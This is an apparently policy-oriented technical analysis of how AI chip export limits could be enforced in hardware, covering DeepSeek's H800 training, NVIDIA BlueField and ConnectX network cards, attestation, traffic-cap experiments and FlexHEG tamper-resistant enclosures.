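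In the worst case, a token's eight experts would be in eight different servers, and InfiniBand would have to carry its data eight times. DeepSeek prevented this by changing the model's routing rule to pick each token's experts from at most four servers. The sending GPU transmits one copy of the token to the GPU in the same position in each of those servers, and that GPU passes it over NVLink to the GPUs that hold the chosen experts. InfiniBand therefore carries at most four copies.

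The four-server rule reduces InfiniBand traffic, and the export limit did not cut InfiniBand bandwidth, so the limit probably doesn't explain the rule. NVLink is nine times as fast as a 400-gigabit card on an H100 and four times as fast on an H800, so the rule would have been even more attractive on the unrestricted chip.

The reduced NVLink also had capacity to spare for this traffic. DeepSeek calculated that because NVLink ran at 160 GB/s and the network between servers at 50 GB/s, NVLink could pass each arriving token to an average of 3.2 experts in each server without falling behind. That allows about 13 experts across four servers, and the model uses eight.

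Moving the data also took up part of each GPU's computing capacity. A GPU does its arithmetic in units called streaming multiprocessors, which are loosely comparable to the cores of an ordinary processor. DeepSeek set aside 20 of the H800's 132 units, about 15%, for communication. These units sent data over InfiniBand, forwarded it between InfiniBand and NVLink, added up the experts' results and converted number formats. DeepSeek's engineers wrote some of this code in low-level GPU instructions to keep it from interfering with the units that were still computing.

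This loss is real, but again the reduced links explain at most part of it. The units were busy because the data had to cross between two different networks, as it would in an H100 cluster. DeepSeek recommends that chip makers add a separate communication processor to take over this work.

Even so, communication between servers took about as long as the computation, so waiting for it would have made each step take roughly twice as long. DeepSeek wrote a scheduling method called DualPipe that feeds batches of data through the model from both ends at once, so that a GPU can compute on one batch while another is in transit. According to the technical report, this made the communication between experts overlap completely with computation. DualPipe requires two copies of the model's parameters, but DeepSeek found that this added little memory because it had spread the experts over so many GPUs.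 DeepSeek also sent tokens to the experts as 8-bit numbers, which halved the traffic compared with the usual 16-bit numbers.

The export limit most clearly affected tensor parallelism, another name for tensor slicing. DeepSeek trained without it, and the 2025 paper gives the limited NVLink bandwidth as the reason. The technical report gives a slightly different but compatible reason, that the engineers had saved enough memory elsewhere to avoid a method they thought had high overhead. Neither paper compares the run with the same run on H100s, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the bandwidth cut slowed training.

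When DeepSeek serves the finished model to users, it sends all traffic between experts through the network cards instead of the reduced NVLink ports. This leaves the computing units free. With 400-gigabit cards and one expert per GPU, DeepSeek puts the theoretical ceiling at 67 tokens per second for each user. The ceiling would be about 1,200 on NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72, whose NVLink connects 72 GPUs. NVLink is faster in an H100 server than in an H800 server, but it connects only eight GPUs in both. For a model spread this widely, the number of GPUs that NVLink connects therefore matters more than the speed that the export rule reduced.

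The H800 had slower NVLink connections between chips than the H100. Exchanging 140 GB of gradients over NVLink takes an H800 about 0.7 seconds, compared with about 0.31 seconds for an H100. The H800 did not restrict which chips could use those connections, and nothing in it would have stopped DeepSeek from connecting 20,000 of them. The network cards were also unchanged.

### The factory cut as a means of enforcement

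As far as anyone knows, the bandwidth cut has held up well. There is no secret key to steal, so an attacker would have to restore the links on each chip separately. But a regulator who wanted to rely on a cut like this would first need NVIDIA to explain how it works, because fuses and firmware are attacked in quite different ways. A maker's assurance that customers can't reprogram a chip doesn't show that a well-equipped laboratory couldn't.

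Only NVIDIA had to cooperate, and the A800 was in production within months of the ban, far sooner than *Secure, Governable Chips* expects for new on-chip mechanisms. This was probably because turning off some links needs no new circuits, and because NVIDIA could not sell its best chips in China without a licence until it had done so. The same incentive led NVIDIA to give up the feature its customers would miss least, and a regulator who lets the maker choose which ports to limit should expect the same.

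As with a Fixed Set, removing the limit requires replacing the accelerator. Smuggled A100 boards would be easy to use, since NVIDIA's setup instructions for the A100 and A800 are the same apart from the number of links. Faster network cards would be of limited help, because the H800's PCIe connection carries about 64 GB/s each way and a 400-gigabit card already uses 50 GB/s of that.

The cut did not affect chips already in service, so A100s that Chinese companies had bought before August 2022 kept all 12 links. If NVIDIA made the cut in firmware, it could in principle limit older chips through an update, though owners could decline it. If it used fuses or packaging, there may be no practical way to limit older chips outside a factory. Tightening the rule did not affect installed chips either. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s and released it fourteen months after the bureau moved to stop sales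 of the H800.

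## BlueField and ConnectX cards in a GB300 rack

The 2022 export rule cut the H800's NVLink bandwidth by more than half but did not limit its network cards, which DeepSeek used to join 256 servers into one cluster. A regulator could instead enforce the limit in the network cards. NVIDIA's GB300 rack is a useful test of this idea because it contains two kinds of card. The BlueField-3 has its own processors and can enforce rules that the server cannot change. The ConnectX-8, which carries most of the traffic between racks, has no such processors.

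### Five network devices in each tray

Each compute tray holds four GPUs, two Grace processors and five network devices. Four are ConnectX-8 SuperNICs, one for each GPU. They sit in pairs on two mezzanine boards (small circuit boards stacked on the main one), one for each Grace processor. The fifth device is a BlueField-3 DPU with two ports. NVIDIA's *Manual Addition of GB200/GB300 Rack Entries* warns administrators that the GB300 tray has only one BlueField-3, a change from the GB200. A full rack of 18 trays therefore has 72 ConnectX-8s and 18 BlueFields, and a cluster of eight racks has 576 and 144, according to NVIDIA's *Appendix B*.

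The ConnectX-8s carry traffic between trays, which NVIDIA calls east-west. The BlueField carries management, storage and user traffic. The next table shows how much data a tray can send by each route, counting one direction only. Its value for Vera Rubin's NVLink is based on the reduced figure of 3 TB/s per GPU, which counts both directions, rather than NVIDIA's earlier target of 3.6 TB/s.

| Route out of a tray | GB300 NVL72 | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
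|---|---|---|
| NVLink | 3,600 GB/s | 6,000 GB/s |
| SuperNICs | 400 GB/s (four ConnectX-8) | 800 GB/s (eight ConnectX-9) |
| DPU | 60 GB/s (one BlueField-3) | 100 GB/s (one BlueField-4) |

In a GB300 tray, a rule enforced only in the BlueField would cover 60 of the 460 GB/s that the network cards can send, or 13%. Suppose two racks need to exchange the 140 GB of gradients from the Fixed Set example. If the GPUs divide the data evenly among the trays, each rack's 72 ConnectX-8s can send it in about 0.02 seconds, unaffected by the rule. The rule would mostly slow the loading of training data and the sending of answers to users, both of which a pod limit is supposed to allow.

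The rack's 18 BlueField cards could send the same gradients in about 0.13 seconds if the storage network were fast enough, so a regulator would have to control them as well as the ConnectX cards.

Neither card handles NVLink traffic. This matters less if the regulator treats the whole rack as one pod, because the NVLink wiring ends at the rack and the 90 network devices form most of the pod's boundary. Pods smaller than a rack would need a limit in the NVSwitches, which a later section covers.

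Even slow ports can together exceed a low bandwidth cap. Lenovo Press lists a 1-gigabit Ethernet debugging port on each tray of Lenovo's GB300 rack. 18 of these ports could carry 2.25 GB/s, more than twice the cap the Bureau of Industry and Security suggested in 2023 for a set of 256 accelerators.

### A DPU and a SuperNIC

The BlueField-3 has its own Arm cores, which run Linux. According to NVIDIA's user guide, the DPU models have 16 of these cores and the SuperNIC models have eight. NVIDIA also calls the ConnectX-8 a "SuperNIC", so the name doesn't distinguish BlueField cards from ConnectX cards.

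NVIDIA's *Modes of Operation* describes three ways to run a BlueField. In NIC mode, the BlueField-3's Arm cores are inactive and the card behaves like a ConnectX. NVIDIA ships BlueField-3 SuperNICs in this mode, which saves power and improves network performance. In DPU mode, software on the Arm cores manages all traffic to and from the server. Zero-trust mode is DPU mode with extra restrictions on the server.

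An administrator can turn on a BlueField-3 SuperNIC's Arm cores by switching the card from NIC mode to DPU mode. Some clusters connect their accelerators through these cards, so they already have unused processors on the path that a peer limit needs to cover. A GB300 rack has none there, because its ConnectX-8s have no Arm cores.

The GB300 reference design runs its BlueField in DPU mode, but by default anyone with administrator rights on the server can return the card to NIC mode with one command and a restart. This takes the Arm cores and their rules out of the network path. The operator can block that command, but an owner who wanted to escape a peer limit would have no reason to do so.

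### How zero-trust mode enforces a rule

NVIDIA intended zero-trust mode for data centres that don't trust the software on their own servers, usually because a customer has rented the whole machine. It works as follows:

1. An administrator turns the mode on from the card's Arm cores or from its baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer for remote management. The BMC has its own 1-gigabit network port. The server's command line can neither turn the mode on nor turn it off.
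2. The server loses control of the card's settings. It can no longer install firmware, claim ownership of the network ports, read the hardware counters or use the card's tracing tools. It also loses RShim, an internal connection to the Arm cores. To the server, the card now looks like an ordinary NIC.
3. When the card starts, it blocks the server's network access until a virtual switch, a program on the Arm cores, has loaded its rules. The server's network driver can't load until the card's own driver has finished setting up.
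4. The virtual switch examines the first packet of each new flow, meaning a stream of packets between the same two endpoints. It decides what to do with the flow and writes a matching rule into the embedded switch, a circuit in the card's networking hardware.
5. The embedded switch applies that rule to the remaining packets without sending them through the Arm cores. It can forward them or drop them. To slow a flow, the card can hold packets back whenever they exceed a byte allowance.

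NVIDIA's default rules open the connection automatically at the end of the third step. A regulator would need to replace them with rules that let traffic within the permitted set pass at full speed and slow all other traffic. Each card counts only its own traffic, so a cap on the whole rack has to be divided among the cards. If all traffic leaving the rack had to go through its 18 BlueFields, a rack-wide cap of 1 GB/s would give each about 56 MB/s.

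These rules match network addresses, which an outside device can copy. The cards would therefore also have to encrypt traffic within the set, using keys that the server can't read.

NVIDIA's *RDG for DPF Zero Trust (DPF-ZT) with HBN Service v26_4* (2026) sets up the mode on two servers, each with one BlueField-3 as its only connection to the high-speed network. A routing program on the card's Arm cores handles all the server's traffic, and administrators manage the cards over a separate network. This is close to what a peer limit needs, and one of the prototypes in the next section uses a DPU. But in a GB300 tray, traffic could also leave through the four ConnectX-8s.

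### What the ConnectX-8 can do on its own

The ConnectX-8 has many of the same packet-handling features. Its NVIDIA manual lists tables of rules that match packets and act on them, hardware virtual switching, traffic priorities, and circuits for three kinds of network encryption. The card could therefore treat traffic with permitted peers differently from other traffic.

The server normally controls what goes into a ConnectX card's tables, so the server's owner can remove a rule as easily as add one. NVIDIA's *mlxprivhost* tool can lock a server out of a BlueField's settings, but it supports only BlueField devices, not ConnectX cards.

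NVIDIA could solve this with new firmware that either contains a fixed limit or accepts a list of permitted peers only if a regulator has signed it. The firmware would have to apply the limit before the server's own rules, so that the server could add restrictions but not remove the regulator's. The card's secure boot would protect the code that enforces the limit. This seems practical because the rule-matching hardware already exists, but only NVIDIA can sign the firmware.

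### BlueField-4 takes control of the SuperNICs

The Vera Rubin NVL72, which NVIDIA lists as in full production, closes much of the gap between the two kinds of card. Each tray has one BlueField-4 and eight ConnectX-9s, according to Hashrate Index. That makes two ConnectX-9s per GPU. NVIDIA's *Key Components of DGX SuperPOD* lists each ConnectX-9 at up to 800 gigabits per second.

NVIDIA added a feature called BlueField Astra, which gives the BlueField-4 DPU a dedicated connection to every ConnectX-9 in the tray. The DPU sets the rules and monitors the traffic, while the ConnectX-9s apply the rules in their own hardware. The server's operating system can send data through the ConnectX-9s but can't configure them. NVIDIA describes this as the first time the DPU controls all network traffic into and out of a compute node.

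Traffic between accelerators does not have to pass through the BlueField-4, whose own port carries only 800 gigabits per second. According to NVIDIA's account of the design, one set of rules can therefore cover 7.2 terabits per second per tray, made up of that port and 1.6 terabits per second for each of the four GPUs. That is 900 GB/s each way, while a BlueField-3 in a GB300 tray can enforce rules on 60 GB/s.

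The BlueField-4 also starts the server and loads its operating system over the network, so it can apply its rules before the customer's software runs. Its 64 Arm cores have more than enough capacity to run a program that checks whether peers are permitted.

Astra makes a limit at the rack boundary much more realistic, since 18 DPUs could enforce it on all the rack's network cards. But it does not cover NVLink, and not every machine with a BlueField-4 supports it. NVIDIA's June 2026 datasheet lists it only for "select" Rubin platforms with ConnectX-9 cards. NVIDIA also designed Astra for cloud providers that need to control their customers, so the provider writes the rules, even though the provider may want to break a peer limit.

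### Who holds the keys

A BlueField card has several layers of protection, and different parties control them. NVIDIA controls the lowest layer, secure boot, because it signs the firmware and burns a fingerprint of its public key into fuses on the chip, according to its description of the boot process.

The operator has much more control over the operating system on the Arm cores. Operators can install their own keys for checking its signature, according to an older NVIDIA guide. A more recent NVIDIA manual shows that anyone with the BMC password, which the operator also chooses, can delete the keys and turn the check off. In the 2026 zero-trust guide, NVIDIA requires the same password on every card that its provisioning software manages, so a leak would expose all of them.

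Zero-trust mode therefore protects well against a tenant but poorly against the owner, who can log in to the Arm cores or the BMC and lift the restrictions without breaking any cryptography. A regulator could demand the password and install its own keys, but it would have to take part whenever the operator updated the card's operating system or changed the network layout. It would probably be better for NVIDIA to build the limit into signed firmware, as with the ConnectX-8.

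Remote attestation would let the regulator check some of this from a distance. NVIDIA (2025) lists secure boot, encryption of the memory that stores the firmware, and attestation using an industry standard called SPDM for the ConnectX-8. NVIDIA's *ConnectX-8 Certificates* describes a chain of six certificates. Three are part of the firmware image, the factory adds the fourth in write-protected memory, and the card creates the last two each time it starts. Those two contain fingerprints of the hardware configuration and the firmware, and the card signs its attestation response with the sixth certificate's key.

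The card also has spare slots for a customer's own certificates. A regulator might put a certificate in one of these slots on each card it registers, which would help it recognise a substitute card.

The fingerprints don't include the rules in the packet tables. A ConnectX-8 with genuine firmware would give a valid response whether its table blocked every outside peer or none. For attestation to help enforce a peer limit, NVIDIA would have to include a fingerprint of the active rules, or write firmware that runs only with a list signed by the regulator.

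Attackers can also exploit flaws in the firmware. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23351* (2026), a July notice from Spain's cybersecurity institute, gave a flaw in ConnectX and BlueField devices a severity score of 9.0 out of 10. The flaw could let a local user with access to one of the card's virtual interfaces run their own code on the device. An earlier alert from the UAE Cyber Security Council covered a flaw in the BlueField's management interface that could let an attacker with local access change its configuration without permission. Dell's *DSA-2026-121* (2026) listed the ConnectX-8 among cards that needed new firmware to fix security problems.

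NVIDIA fixes such flaws with updates, which an owner could decline. A regulator could require attestation that the card runs a recent version, but this would not reveal a flaw that only the owner knew about. An attack on the running card might also leave the fingerprints unchanged, because the card measures its firmware at start-up.

### Replacing the card

Instead of attacking the card, the owner could replace it with a different one. The BlueField-3 is an ordinary PCIe card, and NVIDIA's user guide includes instructions for removing it. In Lenovo's GB300 tray, it occupies a standard sixteen-lane slot. To replace it in the DGX B300, a different NVIDIA server, a technician slides out a bay and reconnects two power cables and two PCIe cables, according to NVIDIA's *BlueField-3 I/O Bay Replacement*.

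A ConnectX-8 on a mezzanine board takes more work to remove. For the GB200 NVL4, a related server, Lenovo instructs technicians to remove the tray, take off its cover and a cross bar, disconnect all the cables from the board that holds the GPUs, and protect the pipes that carry cooling water. Lenovo's *Replace components in the tray (Trained technician only)* still treats the ConnectX-8 module as a separate replaceable part.

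Lenovo's *Hardware replacement procedures* for the GB300 NVL72 covers replacing a whole compute tray but lists no network card as a separate part. This maintenance policy would make an unusual repair easier to notice but wouldn't prevent one, because an owner with skilled staff could still open the tray.

The simplest substitute for a ConnectX-8 with a limit is a ConnectX-8 without one. NVIDIA also sells the chip on standard plug-in cards, and any sold before a rule took effect would lack the new firmware. Several other companies make alternatives:

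- AMD sells the Pensando family of DPUs, and AMD's *High-Performance Front-End Networking* names Microsoft, Oracle and IBM among the companies that have worked with it. AMD measured 782 gigabits per second on its newest model, Salina. It markets these cards for the front-end network, so they compete with the BlueField more than with the ConnectX-8. It also makes a separate card, Pollara, for traffic between accelerators.
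- Broadcom announced Thor Ultra, an 800-gigabit card for AI clusters, in October 2025.
- Intel makes DPUs under the name infrastructure processing units.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) has shown on a large scale that NVIDIA's accelerators work with another company's network cards. Its version of the GB200 NVL72 uses Amazon's EFAv4 network adapter, which provides 28.8 terabits per second in total for 72 GPUs, or 400 gigabits per second each. AWS combines the adapter with NVIDIA's technology for transferring data directly between GPUs in different servers, bypassing the operating system. *Amazon EC2 P6e UltraServers and P6 instances*, from AWS, also lists EFAv4 for the family that includes its GB300 racks.

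Limits enforced on AWS's network adapters would leave the same gap as limits on NVIDIA's cards, because they would miss NVLink traffic within a rack. According to AWS's *Use P6e-GB200 UltraServers with Amazon EKS*, the adapters carry traffic between racks, while GPUs within a rack can communicate over NVLink.

### Pairing the accelerator with its card

The AWS racks show the main weakness of putting the limit in the network card. The GPU supplies the computing power that the regulator wants to control, and it works without an NVIDIA network card, so an owner can replace the limited card and keep using the GPU. To prevent this, the GPU would have to stop working, or at least stop exchanging data at high speed, unless it was connected to a card that enforced the limit.

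The GPU could start with its PCIe connection limited to a low speed and require attestation from the card. If the card's firmware was on a list of approved versions, the two devices would agree on a secret key, encrypt the data between them and raise the speed. They would repeat the check from time to time in case someone had changed the card.

The ConnectX-8 can already produce the signed response, but the GPU would need new firmware to request it and act on the result. NVIDIA might be able to add this to GPUs already in service with an update, but an owner could decline it. If the GPU's circuits can't encrypt the connection to a network card, the owner might let a genuine card answer the challenge and then divert the data to another device.

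If the GPU only confirmed that an approved card was present, an owner could leave that card in place but idle and connect a second card elsewhere in the tray. The GPU would therefore have to refuse fast transfers with every PCIe device except the approved card. It would also have to limit its separate link to the Grace processor, which could otherwise pass the data to a card of the owner's choice. The GPU would then enforce a large part of the limit itself, and the network card would mainly decide which outside traffic may pass.

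NVIDIA makes both parts in a standard GB300, so it could build such a pairing on its own. If the GPU accepted only NVIDIA cards, AWS could not use its own, and NVIDIA's competitors could argue strongly that it was using security to exclude them. If the GPU accepted other suppliers' cards, each supplier would have to enforce the same limit and protect its signing keys equally well, because an owner would choose the card with the weakest security.

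With pairing, a broken or wrongly rejected card would also leave a working GPU idle. The operator would need a supply of approved replacements, and a regulator would need a way to approve them quickly. Repairs would be simple if each GPU accepted any genuine card with current firmware. Restricting each GPU to one registered card would give the owner fewer ways to cheat, but someone would have to authorise every replacement.

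## Three attempts to put the limit at the network card

A network card can enforce a peer limit only if the server's owner can't change its rules. Three groups outside the chip makers have worked on this, each with more hardware protecting the rule than the last. Diana Sarbakysh and Art Moskvin counted traffic with software on ordinary servers. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, used data processing units (DPUs). The flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) proposal would seal the card and the accelerators in a protective case, but it exists only as a design.

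### Counting traffic in software

In July 2026, Sarbakysh and Moskvin ran real jobs to test whether counting bytes is enough to tell training from serving (*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*). Aaron Scher, who supervised the project, had co-written the earlier *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, which relied on calculations to support bandwidth limits.

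The cluster had only two rented servers, each with two NVIDIA A100 GPUs. These A100s had no NVLink, so the pair in each server exchanged data over PCIe at about 32 GB/s. The servers were joined by a single 100-gigabit Ethernet link, which can carry 12.5 GB/s each way.

A small program on each server read the counters for network and PCIe traffic and sent the figures to a database every 15 seconds. Another program raised an alert if traffic between the servers stayed above 1 MB/s or exceeded 2 GB in an hour. For training, Sarbakysh and Moskvin used Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, and a smaller mixture-of-experts model. For serving, they used a text model, an image generator and a video generator.

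| Job | Traffic between the two servers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | about 1 GB/s in one comparison, 2 to 3 GB/s in others |
| Low-communication training | almost none, with bursts of 150 to 200 MB/s |
| Generating text | about 10 kB/s |
| Generating images | bursts of about 700 kB/s |
| Proposed cap | 1 MB/s |

Ordinary training used about 100,000 times as much bandwidth as text generation. The choice of jobs explains some of this gap. The training software had split one copy of the model across all four GPUs, so the servers had to combine gradients and also fetch parts of the weights from each other on every pass. An owner planning around a limit would keep a whole copy in each server. The text model, Llama 2 70B, ran within one server, so hardly anything except requests and answers crossed the link. Generating text with a model spread over several servers would require far more traffic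 between them, and the regulator would have to treat those servers as one pod.

#### Low-communication training

Sarbakysh and Moskvin also tried to evade their own alert with DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), which Douillard and colleagues published in 2023. As in the Fixed Set example, each server trains alone for many steps between exchanges. The servers then average the total change in their weights and continue from the result. Exchanging once every 500 steps cut the total traffic from over 10 TB to about 100 GB.

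The alert still caught it, because each exchange caused a burst at least 150 times the proposed cap. But an owner could send the same data slowly while the next steps run. The changes to 8 billion weights take up 16 GB at two bytes each. At just under 2 GB an hour, sending them would take a little over eight hours and set off neither alert. Compressing each change to four bits would cut this to about two hours. Without compression, the changes to 70 billion weights would take about 70 hours. Whether such a run is practical depends on how long the servers can train between exchanges.

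Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested only a basic form of DiLoCo and leave open whether a dangerous training run could work with much less traffic. They raise the same question about reinforcement learning and LoRA. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many answers and learns from their scores, so much of the work looks like ordinary serving. LoRA trains only a small fraction of a model's weights, so there is much less to exchange.

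#### Choosing the cap

The 1 MB/s cap suits servers with two A100s, but a regulator couldn't simply apply it to larger machines. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a 72-GPU system serving DeepSeek-R1 might produce 10,000 tokens per second on each GPU. At two bytes per token, the whole system would exceed the cap, at about 1.4 MB/s. The image generator came close to the cap at only one request every two seconds. They suggest starting at 1 to 10 megabits per second, or 0.125 to 1.25 MB/s, and negotiating a higher cap with operators who can show that they need it.

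Loading a model is a bigger problem, because the 140 GB of weights in Llama 2 70B would take about 39 hours to arrive at 1 MB/s. One proposal is to allow occasional bursts. DiLoCo exchanges are also occasional bursts, but they have to send data out as well as bring it in, so the exception would have to cover incoming data only. Another proposal is safer but takes more work. The operator first puts the weights on a server that the inspector trusts, and the inspector checks them before they enter the cluster.

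#### Why the operator could fake the figures

Sarbakysh and Moskvin themselves call this version "trivially spoofable". The monitoring program runs on the operator's servers, so the operator can alter the program or change its figures before the inspector receives them. They think an average developer could do this easily. The program also covers only the main Ethernet card and PCIe, so it would not count traffic through a management port.

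The experiment is therefore much more useful as evidence about traffic than as a test of enforcement. It measured a large difference between a few common jobs on four GPUs, which supports the case for a bandwidth cap. Preventing an operator from faking the figures would require moving the counting to hardware the operator doesn't control.

### Amodo's limit on each tray

A DPU is an obvious place to move it, because zero-trust mode prevents the server's software from accessing the card's settings. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that Amodo built a prototype in 2026 that uses DPUs to limit each tray's bandwidth. They describe the work as a success but give no card model, bandwidth figure or test results, so it is hard to judge how well the limiter would resist an owner trying to bypass it.

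This approach has an advantage over a list of permitted peers because the DPU doesn't have to identify the recipient. If the accelerators in one tray are the whole permitted set, the DPU can slow everything that leaves the tray. It needs no list or keys, and an outside device gains nothing by copying a permitted address.

However, the tray must have no other fast connection to the outside. This is practical in an eight-GPU H100 server, where NVLink stays inside the server. In a GB300 rack, NVLink joins the trays, so the boundary has to go around the rack or a larger group, as in Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*.

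A server under a tight cap also needs far fewer network cards. If a DGX H100 may send only 1 MB/s, a single DPU has ample capacity, and the operator could remove the eight cards that serve the GPUs. Empty slots are much easier to inspect than the firmware of eight cards, though the owner could put the cards back after the inspection.

### Recording traffic on a BlueField-3

Amodo has published detailed results for a related task, recording what passes through a network link. Its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot the company is building on a rack of NVIDIA H200s, in which a verifier would check an operator's claims by repeating some of the computation. To do this, the verifier needs a trustworthy record of the data that went in and out.

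Storing all the data would take too much space, so the recorder stores a hash of each packet, which is a short fingerprint calculated from the packet's contents. If the operator later hands over a different packet, its hash won't match the record.

Amodo's *Network Traffic Hashing* describes tests aimed at a link of 400 gigabits per second, or 50 GB/s. At that speed, 595 million of the smallest Ethernet packets can arrive each second. A 64-bit hash would be too short, because two different packets would be likely to share a hash within about nine seconds. Amodo therefore looked for methods that produce hashes of at least 128 bits.

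The engineers tried two ways of calculating hashes on a BlueField-3 with 16 Arm cores and a 400-gigabit port. When they ran the calculation as ordinary software on the Arm cores, none of the hashing methods reached 400 gigabits per second. They then used the card's encryption circuits, which can also calculate hashes. Throughput levelled off at about 162 gigabits per second, about 40% of the port's speed, whatever the packet size.

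The encryption circuits were not what held it back. For each packet, the card had to:

1. read the packet from its memory into the encryption circuits;
2. calculate the fingerprint;
3. write both the packet and the fingerprint back to memory.

Every packet therefore crossed the memory connection twice, and that connection ran out of capacity. The test used data already in memory. With live traffic, the card would also have to write each arriving packet to memory first, which would probably lower the speed further.

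NVIDIA advertises encryption at the full 400 gigabits per second, but that speed applies to packets the card encrypts as they pass through. In that mode, the card reports to software only whether a packet passed its check. To get the fingerprint itself, the software has to copy the whole packet to memory, which brings back the original bottleneck. The fingerprint also depends on the packet's sequence number, so two packets carrying the same data would get different fingerprints. Amodo concludes that the BlueField-3 is not a workable recorder by either method.

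An ordinary server with a 32-core AMD processor did much better. It kept up with a nearly full 400-gigabit link when packets were 1,500 bytes or larger, but fell behind with packets of 512 bytes or less. But even if each server could handle half the traffic of a ConnectX-8, recording everything from the 72 ConnectX-8 cards in a GB300 rack would take 144 servers, which would fill about seven racks. Amodo plans to look next at FPGAs, chips whose circuits an engineer can rearrange after manufacture, because they could do the same work in much less space.

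#### Why a cap needs less work

Amodo's result isn't evidence against using a BlueField-3 to limit traffic. The card has to process every byte of a packet's contents and store the result to record it, but needs only the packet's length and perhaps its address to limit traffic. With a cap of 1 MB/s, the card could let through one 9,000-byte packet about every nine milliseconds.

The card's switching hardware can do this as packets pass, without copying them into the memory used by the Arm cores. NVIDIA designed the BlueField-3 to process network traffic at its full 400 gigabits per second, and counting bytes is among the simplest things it does. A limiter also needs far less storage than a recorder. It keeps a running total for each rule, while a recorder storing a 16-byte hash of each 9,000-byte packet on a full 400-gigabit link would fill more than 7 terabytes a day.

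A cap also makes recording much easier. A DPU that lets only 1 MB/s out of a tray can hash 162 gigabits per second, about 20,000 times what it needs to record all the traffic. The verifier could then check what the operator sent as well as how much, which might reveal a slow DiLoCo exchange that stayed under the cap. The operator could encrypt the exchange, so the verifier would have to insist on being able to match the record to requests and answers.

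### FlexHEG and the network card

In both attempts, the owner can still open the server. FlexHEG is meant to solve this with two parts. A guarantee processor checks what an accelerator is doing and enforces agreed rules, and a secure enclosure keeps the owner from interfering with the processor or the accelerator. The processor accepts new rules only if enough of the parties to an agreement have signed them.

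In *Interim Report*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) preferred a separate processor sealed in with each accelerator. They also listed several alternatives: new firmware for existing accelerators, a processor built into the accelerator chip, a bolt-on monitor, and controls in network switches or the server's main processors. The network card was not among them. The following April, in *Part II*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) compared existing server parts that could take on the job: processors on the AI chip, its high-bandwidth memory, the network card and a plug-in module for managing the server.

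The card's maker could give it this role by writing new firmware for the processors it already contains, or another company could build a replacement card. Either way, the card becomes what Petrie and Aarne call an interlock, a component that data must pass through to enter or leave the accelerator. The interlock doesn't have to rely on the accelerator's own reports, because it handles the data directly.

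Their method for forming a cluster shows how such a card could enforce a peer limit:

1. The operator declares which devices will send data to which others.
2. Each card asks an outside authority for permission and for the recipients' public keys. The authority can refuse, or attach a limit on bandwidth or time.
3. The card creates a random session key and sends it to each approved recipient, encrypted so that only that recipient can read it.
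4. The card encrypts everything it sends with the session key. Any other device that receives the data can't use it.

In another version, each card looks up the keys in a stored table. The card doesn't have to contact an authority, but nobody reviews the cluster before it starts, and any limit on the cluster's size would have to be in the card's own rules.

Network cards are well suited to the fourth step because many already have circuits that encrypt data at full speed. By contrast, Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all of an H100's NVLink traffic would take the equivalent of about 3% of the chip's computing power.

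The method has a weakness that matters for bridges between pods. AI jobs often send the same data to many chips, so each card uses one session key for all its recipients. An attacker who breaks into one card obtains the keys of every device that sends data to it, and can read their transmissions or forge new ones. Petrie and Aarne suggest that cards occasionally use their private keys to sign a summary of what they have sent, which would expose forgeries but wouldn't stop the attacker from reading the data.

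### What the enclosure has to contain

The enclosure must hold the accelerator, the card and the connection between them, because an owner could otherwise replace the card. The card's network port should be the only fast connection out of the enclosure. This would also achieve much of what pairing a GPU with an approved card would, because the owner couldn't reach the GPU to connect anything else.

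Petrie and Aarne show the interlock as the accelerator's only connection to the outside, but NVLink traffic doesn't pass through a network card, so all the GPUs that share NVLink have to be inside the same enclosure. For H100s, the enclosure usually has to hold one server, and for a GB300, the entire rack. The BlueField cards and management ports would also need to be inside, with their outside connections either blocked or subject to the same limit.

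A tamper-evident enclosure lets an inspector see afterwards that the owner broke in, though it doesn't prevent the break-in. The simplest method uses seals and cameras like those that monitor nuclear materials. A more elaborate method puts a fine mesh of conductors in the walls and calculates a secret key from the mesh's electrical properties. Cutting the wall changes those properties, so the device can no longer produce the key or sign valid attestations. This method needs no battery, but generating the key may take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks by itself.

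A tamper-responsive enclosure monitors its walls continuously, on battery power if necessary, and disables the accelerator when it detects a break-in. It could, for example, discharge capacitors through critical parts of the chip. It would be more useful against a government that openly abandons an agreement, because it takes effect without an inspector's visit. But a false alarm would be very expensive, particularly if one enclosure held 72 GPUs.

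Companies have sold small enclosures of this kind for decades to protect encryption keys. IBM and Private Machines, for example, sell devices with the highest rating under FIPS 140, a US security standard. AI accelerators are harder to enclose because they produce so much heat. NVIDIA's B200 GPU gives off up to 1,200 watts, so 72 of them can give off about 86 kilowatts. The designers suggest passing cooling pipes through a protected section of the wall, or keeping the liquid in a closed loop and transferring the heat at the boundary.

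#### Repairs inside a sealed server

The larger the enclosure, the more often someone will need to open it. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training of Llama 3 405B on 16,000 H100s, which was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Meta attributed 78% of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed hardware problems. If hardware faults caused about 70% of all interruptions, each eight-GPU server would have roughly one fault a year. At the same rate, a 72-GPU rack would have about ten a year.

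The maker could include spare accelerators in the enclosure so that it still works after a few failures. This is easier in an NVL72 rack, where every GPU connects to central switches, than in Google's TPU clusters, where chips pass data through their neighbours and a dead one disrupts the routes. Without spares, an approved technician would have to open the enclosure, make the repair and reseal it. Each visit would give the owner a chance to tamper with the equipment, and frequent visits would make an unusual one harder to notice.

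### The card or the GPU's security processor

The main alternative that uses existing hardware is a processor inside the GPU. According to Petrie and Aarne, NVIDIA reportedly puts between 10 and 40 small processors on each GPU. Some of them run the GPU System Processor, which communicates with the server's driver and can access everything in the GPU, including the memory controllers. NVIDIA also appears to have used mathematical proofs to check some of the security code.

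This processor would be much harder to bypass than a network card. It is on the same piece of silicon as the circuits that do the computing, so an owner can't replace it separately, and tapping its internal signals takes specialist equipment. It could also enforce a rule on both NVLink and PCIe if NVIDIA gave its firmware control over them. A network card can read the GPU's memory directly, but the data passes through other components on the way, and a skilled attacker might alter it there. NVIDIA's confidential computing mode, which protects data from the server's owner, currently blocks such reads by outside devices.

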